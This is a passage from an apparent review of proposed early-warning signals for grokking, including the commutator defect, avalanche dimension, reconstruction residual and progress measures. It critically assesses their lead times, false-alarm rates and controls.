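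Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues attribute the oscillations to the shape of the loss surface. For a single weight w with loss hw²/2, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies w by 1 − 0.1h at each step. If the curvature h is 15, the factor is −0.5, so w jumps from one side of the minimum to the other as it shrinks. If h is 0.01, the factor is 0.999 and w hardly moves. A network in a valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor would therefore bounce between the sides while moving slowly along the floor.

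Their measurements fit this description. The largest curvature was high, the smallest was usually close to zero, and both changed abruptly at the slingshots. More than 98% of the variation in the weights during training lay along two directions. But the oscillations do not seem to be necessary for generalisation. Limiting the size of the gradients to reduce the spikes delayed generalisation but did not prevent it.

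### Taking two steps in either order

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures curvature more directly. Starting from the saved weights, one takes a gradient step on a batch of training examples A and then another on a batch B. One then returns to the saved weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. If the gradients are the same everywhere nearby, both orders lead to the same place. The **commutator defect** is the distance between the two endpoints, divided by the lengths of the first steps:

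D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients at the saved weights and η is the step size.

Suppose a network has one weight, w = 1, and η is 0.1. Batch A has the loss w²/2, whose slope is w, and batch B has the loss w, whose slope is always 1. Stepping on A and then B takes the weight to 0.9 and then to 0.8. Stepping on B and then A takes it to 0.9 and then to 0.81. The endpoints differ by 0.01 and the first steps both have length 0.1, so D is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.1) = 1.

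The defect depends on the size of the gradients as well as the curvature. If w is 0.1 instead and batch B's slope is also 0.1, the curvature is unchanged but D is 10. Gradients usually shrink once a network has fitted its training data, so the defect could rise during the plateau even if the curvature did not increase. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss tends to shrink too, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Recording the gradient norms alongside the defect would show how much the shrinking gradients contribute.

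Xu trained two-layer transformers on half the table for six operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. Xu set an alarm to trigger when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its baseline, the median of the first three measurements. Four operations grokked, reaching 90% test accuracy after roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps. In all 12 of these runs, the alarm triggered before test accuracy reached 90%, with a lead of 600–1,600 steps and an average of 1,117. Xu also reports that the defect began rising before test accuracy did, which would make it anticipatory, but gives no lead time relative to a low accuracy threshold such as 10%.

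Each sample of the defect takes four gradient computations, and Xu used the median of nine samples. Measuring the defect every 100 steps would therefore add 36 gradient computations to the 100 that training needs, if the batches are the same size. The extra computation is manageable for a network with 290,000 weights, but Xu notes that the method is hard to scale.

Networks trained on the other two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never grokked, but their defect still rose to 30–50 times its early value, well above the alarm's relative threshold. These runs are imperfect negative controls because some may have partly generalised; Xu reports only that their test accuracy never exceeded 78%. But networks trained without weight decay on the four easier operations also showed a similar acceleration in the defect without generalising.

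By the end of training, the defect had grown at least 513-fold in every run that grokked and at most 47-fold in the others. Xu acknowledges that this separation is visible only in retrospect, because the two groups' curves overlap before grokking. The alarm therefore indicates that the loss surface around the network is changing, but not whether the network will generalise.

### The lead on brackets and commands

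*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu's follow-up, tests the same alarm on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and gives the nesting depth at each position, after training on only 50 strings. The alarm went off before the network generalised in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs, and it never went off in the twelfth.

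In its main results, the paper dates generalisation by 98% test accuracy in three consecutive evaluations. A later analysis of six of the same runs uses the first step at 95% test accuracy instead. The choice changes the lead time considerably.

| Task and seed | Alarm | First step at 95% | Sustained 98% | Lead over 95% | Lead over sustained 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 | 400 | 2,700 |
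| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 | 800 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

On Dyck, the average lead falls from 4,733 steps to 800 when the event is defined as the first step at 95%. The alarm came at step 200 in all three Dyck runs, although they generalised at different times, so its timing did not predict which would generalise first. Measurements were taken every 100 steps, so step 200 falls within the three measurements that set the baseline. An alarm this early may only reflect the network fitting its 50 training strings.

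The paper also reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay. That count means only that none of the controls grokked, so it can't be used to tell how many set off the alarm.

### A power law that cannot set the date

Xu varied the learning rate to see how the lead changes when training is slower. On modular arithmetic, the lead grew as t^1.27, where t is the step at which test accuracy reached 90%. The exponents for SCAN and Dyck, with t measured at sustained 98% accuracy, were 1.18 and 1.13. All three exponents are greater than 1, so the lead takes up a larger share of a slower run. At the lowest learning rate on modular arithmetic, networks took about 136,000 steps to generalise, and the alarm came about 128,000 steps earlier.

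An exponent above 1 is less informative than it seems, because the lead is t minus the step of the alarm. If the alarm always went off at step 1,000, whatever the network did later, a run that generalised at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000, and one that generalised at step 100,000 would have a lead of 99,000. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 1.17, almost the same as for SCAN. In the actual SCAN runs, the alarm stayed between steps 700 and 3,000 while t ranged from 1,700 to 115,000.

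A power law with an exponent above 1 must also fail eventually, because the lead would become longer than the run. This already happens in the SCAN data, where the fitted formula, 0.149 × t^1.18, gives a lead of about 140,000 steps for the slowest run, which took only 115,000.

The formula is also little help for forecasting, because t is what one wants to predict. The alarm step predicts t poorly, even among runs with the same learning rate. Two such SCAN runs both had their alarm at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

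Some of the longest lead times may again come from memorisation. At a learning rate of 0.001, Xu's modular-arithmetic networks had memorised their training pairs by step 500. If memorisation slows in proportion to the learning rate, it could take up to about 17,000 steps at the lowest rate, where the alarm came at about step 8,000. At high learning rates, the alarm often never came. The four operations that grokked were each run at six learning rates with three seeds, for a total of 72 runs, but the power law was fitted only to the 43 with a detectable alarm.

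### Changing the movement

Xu also altered the path of training directly. In the ordinary runs, the attention layers' weights followed a simple path, with 68–83% of their variation along a single direction. From step 500 of each new run, Xu split each gradient into a part along 16 main directions of the earlier path and a remainder, then shrank the remainder. Removing the entire remainder prevented grokking in all 12 runs, and removing three quarters of it delayed grokking by 600–800 steps.

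The complete removal is weak evidence about curvature, because confining the network to 16 random directions also prevented grokking. A network with 290,000 weights can hardly learn anything new when it can move in only 16 directions. Xu relies more on the partial removals, which delayed grokking when they used the main directions but changed its timing by less than 50 steps when they used random ones.

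That comparison is also weak, because sixteen random directions contain less than 1% of a typical gradient. Removing three quarters of the rest therefore shrinks almost the entire gradient by the same factor. AdamW rescales its updates, which largely cancels this change, so the random version would have little effect whether or not the main directions mattered. The experiment shows that emphasising the directions of the old path slows grokking, but it does not isolate the effect of the defect.

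To test the opposite change, Xu pushed the weights along the commutator direction every 50 steps, by 50 to 500 times the length of an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs generalised at about step 3,200, as the unaltered runs did, and pushes in random directions made no difference either. Adding the kind of movement the defect measures therefore did not make grokking happen earlier.

The results differed on the other tasks. On Dyck, a single push brought generalisation forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, and repeated noise perpendicular to the gradient helped almost as much. On SCAN, the push prevented grokking within the training budget, while with the noise the model generalised at step 8,500. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* calls this 32% faster than the fastest unaltered seed, but that seed took about 9,500 steps, so the difference is 11%.

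Neither result shows that a larger defect causes grokking. The noise did not follow the commutator direction, and these experiments included no push in a random direction for comparison. Suppressing movement off the main directions delayed generalisation to about step 4,500 on Dyck, but unaltered Dyck runs with the same learning rate took between 2,900 and 7,500 steps.

### When one direction takes over

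Xu proposed that the defect rises because of a change in the attention layers' query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each input attends to the others. A matrix with two equal leading singular values stretches every direction in their plane equally, so small changes can rotate its leading directions. Once one singular value is clearly larger, the leading direction is stable. Xu suggested that the order of the training batches matters most while the two values are close.

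In one run on modular addition, the gap between the two values was smallest at step 1,700. The defect alarm came at step 2,000, the gap opened at step 2,800, and test accuracy reached 90% at step 3,100. Accuracy may already have been rising when the gap opened, so the opening may only coincide with the rise.

On SCAN and Dyck, the gap was still small when the networks generalised and kept widening for thousands of steps afterwards, so it lagged generalisation, much like the rank of the weight matrices in Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs. Nearly equal singular values are not a distinctive warning of grokking either. The three largest values in the Dyck networks were 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34 before training began, and without weight decay they stayed close together throughout.

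A related measure multiplies the query and key matrices in both orders and takes the size of the difference. It had a local peak no later than the onset in all six SCAN and Dyck runs. But the peak came at step 600 in every Dyck run and at step 1,500 in every SCAN run, regardless of when the network generalised.

The singular values of the updates gave a clearer contrast. Xu put ten successive changes in the attention weights into a matrix and measured the gap between its second and third squared singular values. On modular arithmetic, this gap fell before the onset in all 12 runs with weight decay, by a factor of 40 on average. It fell in only one of 12 runs without weight decay, and that network eventually grokked, at about step 41,700. This is encouraging, but the two groups also differ in weight decay. Xu also calculates the fall using the gap at the grokking step, which isn't known until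 the network groks.

Another measure of movement, the share of the weights' variation along their main direction, began to fall before generalisation on Dyck but was still rising during and after generalisation on SCAN.

### Avalanches in the gradients

The physicist Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, adapted a model of earthquakes to look for connections among gradients. The procedure links the weights in a random graph that has nothing to do with the network's architecture, then follows these steps:

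1. Compute the gradient for a batch and mark the 10% of weights with the largest gradients as active.
2. Let each active weight pass 30% of its gradient to its neighbours in the graph, in equal shares. This can push some of them over the threshold.
3. Repeat for up to 20 rounds and count every activation. The total is the size of the avalanche.
4. Do this for networks with different numbers of weights N, and fit the largest avalanche to N^D.

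The exponent D is the **avalanche dimension**. If N grows tenfold, the largest avalanche grows tenfold when D is 1, about 13-fold when D is 1.12, and about 8-fold when D is 0.92. The method partly accounts for a value near 1, because its first round always activates a tenth of the weights. Wang found that random, unrelated gradients also give a value of about 1, and therefore looks for D crossing 1 at the transition.

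The first experiment trained MLPs of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights, on the XOR of two bits, with six seeds per size. D rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards. But XOR has only four possible inputs and the networks trained on all of them, so there was no held-out data and no delayed generalisation.

In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) then tested transformers of six sizes on addition modulo 59, training on 80% of the table. This time D fell, from 1.12 before the onset at 99% test accuracy to 0.92 after it. Wang interprets the opposite changes in D as evidence that both tasks pass through a shared critical point. For a new task, though, one would not know whether to watch for a rise or a fall in D.

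The measurement of D is also uncertain. In the XOR paper, the redistributed gradients had gone back into training, so Wang checked whether measuring avalanches on a separate copy gave the same result. On modular addition, the two methods' values of D differed by up to 0.14 around the transition, which is at least as large as D's distance from 1 on either side of the crossing.

D stayed above 1 in runs that never grokked. At epoch 100, it was about 1.75 in these runs and 1.02 in those that grokked, and Wang reports that the two groups diverge 100–200 epochs before onset. The comparison is suggestive, but the groups contained different mixes of network sizes, and D depends on how avalanches change with size. Onsets also ranged from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000, so some networks had probably grokked by epoch 100.

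D cannot be computed from a single run, because the exponent comes from comparing networks of several sizes. The crossing also appeared only after Wang aligned the runs by the epoch at which each had grokked, and was not visible when D was plotted against the actual epoch. Measuring an avalanche takes fairly little computation, because the amount grows in proportion to the number of weights, but a forecast would require training networks of several sizes and knowing in advance when they would grok.

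### What a single log can reveal

Most training programs can record the loss and the weight norm at every step with almost no extra computation. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) tested whether such a log contains more information than its values show directly. They grouped values taken at regular intervals into vectors, such as (x₁, x₂, x₃) and (x₂, x₃, x₄), and counted how many neighbours each vector had within a small distance. Doubling that distance doubles the count if the vectors lie along a curve and quadruples it if they lie on a surface, so the growth rate gives an estimate of the dimension.

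The method worked on signals of known dimension. It estimated 1.11 for four tones that were multiples of one frequency, which repeat together, and 3.92 for four tones with unrelated frequencies. A training run is harder because the weights may never return to a region they have passed through, in which case the estimate might not be a true dimension.

On a transformer learning modular addition, a low estimate from the training loss predicted 22 out of 23 loss spikes. A simpler measure of how much the loss fluctuates from step to step predicted all 23, with the same false alarm rate of 2.44 per 10,000 updates. The training loss can therefore be used to predict instability, but the more elaborate analysis did no better than the simpler one. The test did not cover generalisation.

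Karlov and Kravatskiy applied the method to the weight norm to study grokking. They trained transformers on addition modulo 113, with three seeds and one control without weight decay, and on permutations of five objects, with one run of each kind. The estimate was higher during the rise in validation accuracy than before or after it in only two of six comparable runs. When they measured the rise from 20% to 80% instead of 10% to 90%, this was true in only one run. The estimate also varied in the addition control, whose accuracy stayed low.

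With 24 of 26 settings of the estimator, the estimated dimension dipped further around generalisation in every run that grokked than in any control. But after a straight line was subtracted from the weight norm in each window, none of the 26 settings separated the groups. A steady trend can produce such a dip on its own. For example, if the norm falls through 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the pairs of successive values (5, 4), (4, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 1) lie on a straight line, which has a dimension of 1. The dip therefore seems to come from a steady trend in the norm, which a plot of the norm would show.

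## Which signals hold up against runs that never generalise?

Few studies of early signs of grokking have tested an alarm on many failed runs, which memorise but do not generalise within the training budget. In the learning-rate experiments of *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, 27 of the 29 runs on brackets and commands grokked, leaving only two in which the commutator defect could give a false alarm. The alarm based on the Fourier participation ratio, described earlier with the rank measures, went off in all seven transformers that never grokked and in all five MLPs trained on random labels. Alarms long before grokking in successful runs are therefore weak evidence that a measure predicts it, unless researchers also count the alarms in failed runs.

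### Scoring an alarm as a forecast

Howe sets out rules for scoring such alarms. A forecaster can use only the part of the training log recorded so far, and may raise one alarm per run. An alarm after the event gets zero lead time, and a run that generalises without an alarm counts as a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of failed runs in which the forecaster raises an alarm. Howe caps this rate at 5%, because almost any forecaster can gain lead time by raising alarms more readily.

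The event also needs a fixed threshold. Howe first dated each event to the step at which a run reached half of its own best score, but a single late outlier could move that date, and the best score is unknown until the run ends.

The runs used to choose an alarm rule cannot also show how well it works. Suppose a researcher tries 20 useless rules, each of which goes off in half of all failed runs. Each rule has a 1 in 32 chance of never going off in five failed runs. If the rules behave independently, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 20 never goes off. That rule would appear to have no false alarms, yet it would go off in about half of new failed runs. Howe therefore fixes each rule on one set of runs and tests it on another.

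Evaluations should report both a signal's lead time and how well it ranks runs by when they generalise. A signal that always fires at the same early step can have a long lead time without indicating which run will generalise first. One that fires just before generalisation ranks the runs perfectly but leaves no time to act.

### How much a clean record proves

An alarm with a true false-alarm rate f stays silent in all n failed runs with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence bound on f after n failed runs without a false alarm, f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

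| Failed runs, all without an alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |

An alarm that never goes off in 12 failed runs could still have a false-alarm rate above 20%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes at least 59 failed runs without a false alarm. Howe requires at least five failed runs in each set, which prevents the worst mistakes but is far too few to confirm the 5% cap.

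The calculation also assumes that the failed runs are a random sample of the failures that will occur when the alarm is in use. Networks trained on shuffled labels may be easy to tell apart from networks that grok, but a network that has learned most of the right structure and then stalled is much harder to tell apart. Adding more easy cases lowers the calculated limit without testing the alarm on the hard ones.

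### Howe's 466 grokking runs

Howe applied these rules to 466 existing runs of transformers on modular arithmetic and MLPs on MNIST. Many included interventions that changed the time to generalisation by up to a factor of about 100. In the main result, on MNIST, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, or 60% of the grokking delay. It gave no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. On a further set of runs, with predictions registered in advance, the median lead was 18,000 steps, above the registered target of 5,200.

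Howe dates the event by when performance crosses a fixed threshold and does not report how long before the start of the rise the forecast comes. A lead covering 60% of the delay probably begins on the plateau, but the forecaster cannot be classed as anticipatory without that measurement. Howe reports zero false alarms but not the number of failed runs tested, so the highest plausible false-alarm rate is unknown. Early loss oscillations, which Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues had proposed as a predictor, were one of the baselines, but Howe gives no separate score for them.

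Howe tested how forecasters handle a changed training recipe by fitting them only on unaltered runs and applying them to runs with interventions. The weight norm's median lead fell to zero. The combined forecaster, which had been the best at avoiding false alarms under the original recipe, also failed. A probe of what the network had learned, used without the norm, still gave median leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms when the failed runs resembled successful ones.

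### Why a quiet alarm breaks when the recipe changes

A condition that prevents false alarms under one training recipe can cause missed detections under another. As a simplified example, suppose an alarm goes off when a network has formed enough structure and its weight norm is below 60. Under the original recipe, the norm condition prevents false alarms in networks that form some structure but keep large weights and never generalise. If a new recipe lets networks generalise at a norm of 120, they form the structure but never meet the norm condition, so the alarm misses them.

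Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that pulled together the representations of training pairs with the same answer. The weight norm rose from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet 22 of 30 networks reached 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs. Howe then trained 15 networks without the extra term, rescaling their weights at every step to copy the norm recorded in a matching run that had used it. None of the 15 generalised, although one of the runs they copied had done so after 9,800 epochs. A signal based only on the norm would be the same in that run and its copy, so it could not show which one generalised.

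The same norm reading can also imply very different waits before generalisation, depending on the training recipe. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), raising the clamped norm by 10 made ordinary networks take at least 31 times as long to generalise, but networks trained with the extra loss term took only 1.22 times as long.

Howe partly repaired the forecaster by combining the probe of learned content with a range of norms at which generalisation was possible. Howe took this range from the earlier experiments instead of fitting it to the unaltered runs. Under the changed recipe, this version gave a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the delay, and missed no runs. Howe does not report how many false alarms it gave. The repair also requires knowing how the norm affects generalisation under the new recipe, which researchers would not usually know before trying that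 recipe.

### Failed runs that look successful

On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% cap. Some failed runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before generalising. If a failed run reaches 0.54 on some measure and a successful run is only at 0.45 when a warning would be useful, any threshold low enough to flag the successful run at that point will also flag the failed one.

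In the modular-addition experiments, Howe tracked how much of the embedding's Fourier power lay in its eight strongest frequencies and how closely held-out pairs with the same answer clustered together. All 51 networks that generalised had first crossed a threshold of 0.45 on the first measure or 0.05 on the second. But Howe does not report how many of the 44 networks that failed to generalise also crossed a threshold. At least one did, with 0.54 of its Fourier power in the top eight frequencies and a test accuracy of 28% at the end of training. That network might have generalised with more training, so the signal could have been early rather than false.

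Another candidate, a spectral probe, seemed to avoid the need for labels. In Howe's initial tests it had an apparent lead of 34,200 steps, far longer than the combined forecaster's. It then failed a confirmation test that Howe had registered in advance, because it also gave a signal in new runs that had learned the wrong structure. Howe examined individual runs and found that the probe had mostly detected the intervention, not the approach of generalisation. If an intervention changes a network's spectrum early and most networks with that intervention later generalise, a probe that only detects the intervention will appear to have a very long lead.

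Thresholds fitted on modular arithmetic did not work on MNIST, or vice versa. The reference values for the weight norm and the spectral entropy were likewise specific to one setting.

Howe then applied the scoring rules to the small language models mentioned at the start, in which an attention head that picks out the previous token gave 975 steps' notice of copying and a loss rule with the same ranking gave only 50. Howe also built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another purpose, and trained ten networks on it in a way that prevented them from learning to copy. The head formed anyway, and an alarm based on it alone went off in all ten. Requiring some early copying ability at the same time removed these false alarms, and the combined rule gave none in 33 blocked runs across both kinds of language. That result is still consistent with a false-alarm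 rate of about 9%, and some of the 33 were easy cases, such as one-layer networks that cannot form the copying mechanism.

Howe conducted these studies alone, using small models. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before collecting the data, but did not file them with an outside registry. The successes are more credible because Howe also reports the predictions that failed, including for the spectral probe.

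### The trajectory residual

Wang and colleagues tested a signal that depends on how predictably a network's confidence changes. They trained two-layer transformers on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, for up to 6,000 steps, and calculated the signal as follows:

1. Every two steps, record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples.
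2. Summarise the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.
3. Divide training into windows of 500 steps, and join several successive sets of quantiles into one long vector.
4. Within each window, find the matrix that best turns each vector into the next, and keep its ten leading patterns. This method is called Hankel dynamic mode decomposition.
5. Use those patterns to rebuild the window from its first vector, and divide the size of the error by the size of the actual vectors. The result is the **reconstruction residual**.

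For example, if a single number is tracked and its readings are 8, 4, 2 and 1, multiplying by 0.5 each time reproduces them exactly, so the residual is 0. If the last reading is 5 instead, the best multiplier is about 0.6 and the residual is 0.34. A high residual means a simple linear rule no longer describes how the network's confidence is changing.

Wang and colleagues tested the residual on five runs that generalised and 12 that did not, none of which they had used to develop the method. They tried three alarm rules, each defined relative to the run's own baseline, and counted grokking as starting when test accuracy reached 99%.

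| Alarm rule | Detected before the onset | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window above 5 times the baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Two windows in a row above 10 times | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| One window above 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

Their main rule, the middle one, gave four correct warnings and six false alarms. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 21% to 79%.

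The median lead of 1,068 steps excludes the fifth generalising run, in which the alarm came after the onset. Including that run lowers the median to 574 steps. The reported medians and ranges imply leads of 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps in the four detected runs and an alarm 226 steps late in the fifth. Wang and colleagues do not report when the alarms came relative to the start of the rise in test accuracy, so some may have come after it had begun.

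The main rule also performed very differently on another set of seeds, where it raised no alarms in either the five runs that generalised or the 11 that did not. Across both sets, it detected four of the ten runs that generalised and gave false alarms in six of the 23 that did not.

The failed runs are also hard to interpret. The numbers of runs at each setting imply that all 12 had a weight decay of 0.5 or less, while all five generalising runs had a weight decay of 1, so this setting alone would have separated the two groups perfectly before training began. Some of the runs without weight decay do generalise, but only after more than 500,000 steps. By step 6,000, the runs without weight decay had already reached an average test accuracy of 33%, so some of the six false alarms may reflect real but slow progress.

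Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.93 for the residual. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen generalising run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. With five runs in one group and 12 in the other, 0.93 corresponds to ordering 56 of the 60 pairs correctly. But when they scored each run by its highest residual, on a partly different set of 22 runs, the AUROC was 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. Residuals were often high in runs without weight decay, so the alarm rules compare each run with its own baseline.

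On those 22 runs, the total weight norm separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.98, as one would expect when they differ in weight decay. To test timing, Wang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each signal, aiming for a 50% false-alarm rate on earlier seeds. On new seeds, the residual gave early warning of three out of four onsets, with a median lead of about 274 steps, and the norm gave early warning of none.

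The residual seems to identify a sensitive period. Small random changes to the weights disturbed accuracy about three times as much when the residual was high as when it was low. However, halving the learning rate when the alarm went off prevented grokking in one of ten runs and did not reliably speed it up in the others.

### Progress measures on a checkerboard

On modular addition, restricted and excluded loss, which Nanda and colleagues introduced, changed thousands of steps before test loss did. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) tested whether such early changes also occur on a simpler task. Their network, an MLP with four hidden layers, decides whether two integers from 0 to 47 have the same parity, so the correct answers form a checkerboard on the 48 × 48 grid of all possible pairs. They examined four runs that clearly grokked.

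They adapted the two losses by splitting the network's scores into a checkerboard pattern and a remainder. For example, if the scores on a 2 × 2 grid are 5 and −1 in the first row and 1 and 3 in the second, their average is 2, and the checkerboard part is 2 and −2 in the first row and −2 and 2 in the second. The restricted loss uses the sum of the average and the checkerboard, which is 4 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 4 in the second. The excluded loss uses the original scores minus the checkerboard, which leaves 3 and 1 in both rows.

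The restricted loss on test examples stayed near chance level for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. Lin and Wang took measurements every 25 epochs during this period, so the lead was about two measurements. The excluded loss on training examples kept falling during the plateau and rose only around the time of generalisation.

The second class has two measures, both from Barak and colleagues' work on gradual hidden progress. One is the distance the weights have moved from their starting values, divided by the size of those values. It levelled off early in training. The other is the share of the last hidden layer's Fourier energy that follows the checkerboard. It stayed near zero during the plateau and rose only as the network generalised. Neither class gave useful advance notice, even though Lin and Wang knew the correct rule and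 built it into the measures.

The weight norm also gave little advance warning. In a larger set of 30 runs on this task, its average stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation throughout the plateau and began a sustained fall only around the time test loss improved.

Lin and Wang found an earlier change by altering the weight decay for 500 epochs and recording when the network later generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the alteration had no consistent effect. From about 4,000 epochs before the unaltered run reached 90% test accuracy, larger increases in weight decay consistently made generalisation earlier, and larger decreases made it later. This suggests something had changed inside the network while test accuracy was still at chance. The method cannot serve as a warning, because each measurement requires training ten altered copies until they generalise.

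The four runs came from a selected group. Of 1,000 networks that Lin and Wang trained on the checkerboard task, 177 finished with at least 95% test accuracy, and 105 of those also had the required long plateau and sharp rise. Requiring a sharp rise may have excluded runs whose progress was gradual enough for these measures to detect early. The other 823 networks finished below 95% and could have served as negative controls, but Lin and Wang did not apply the progress measures to them.
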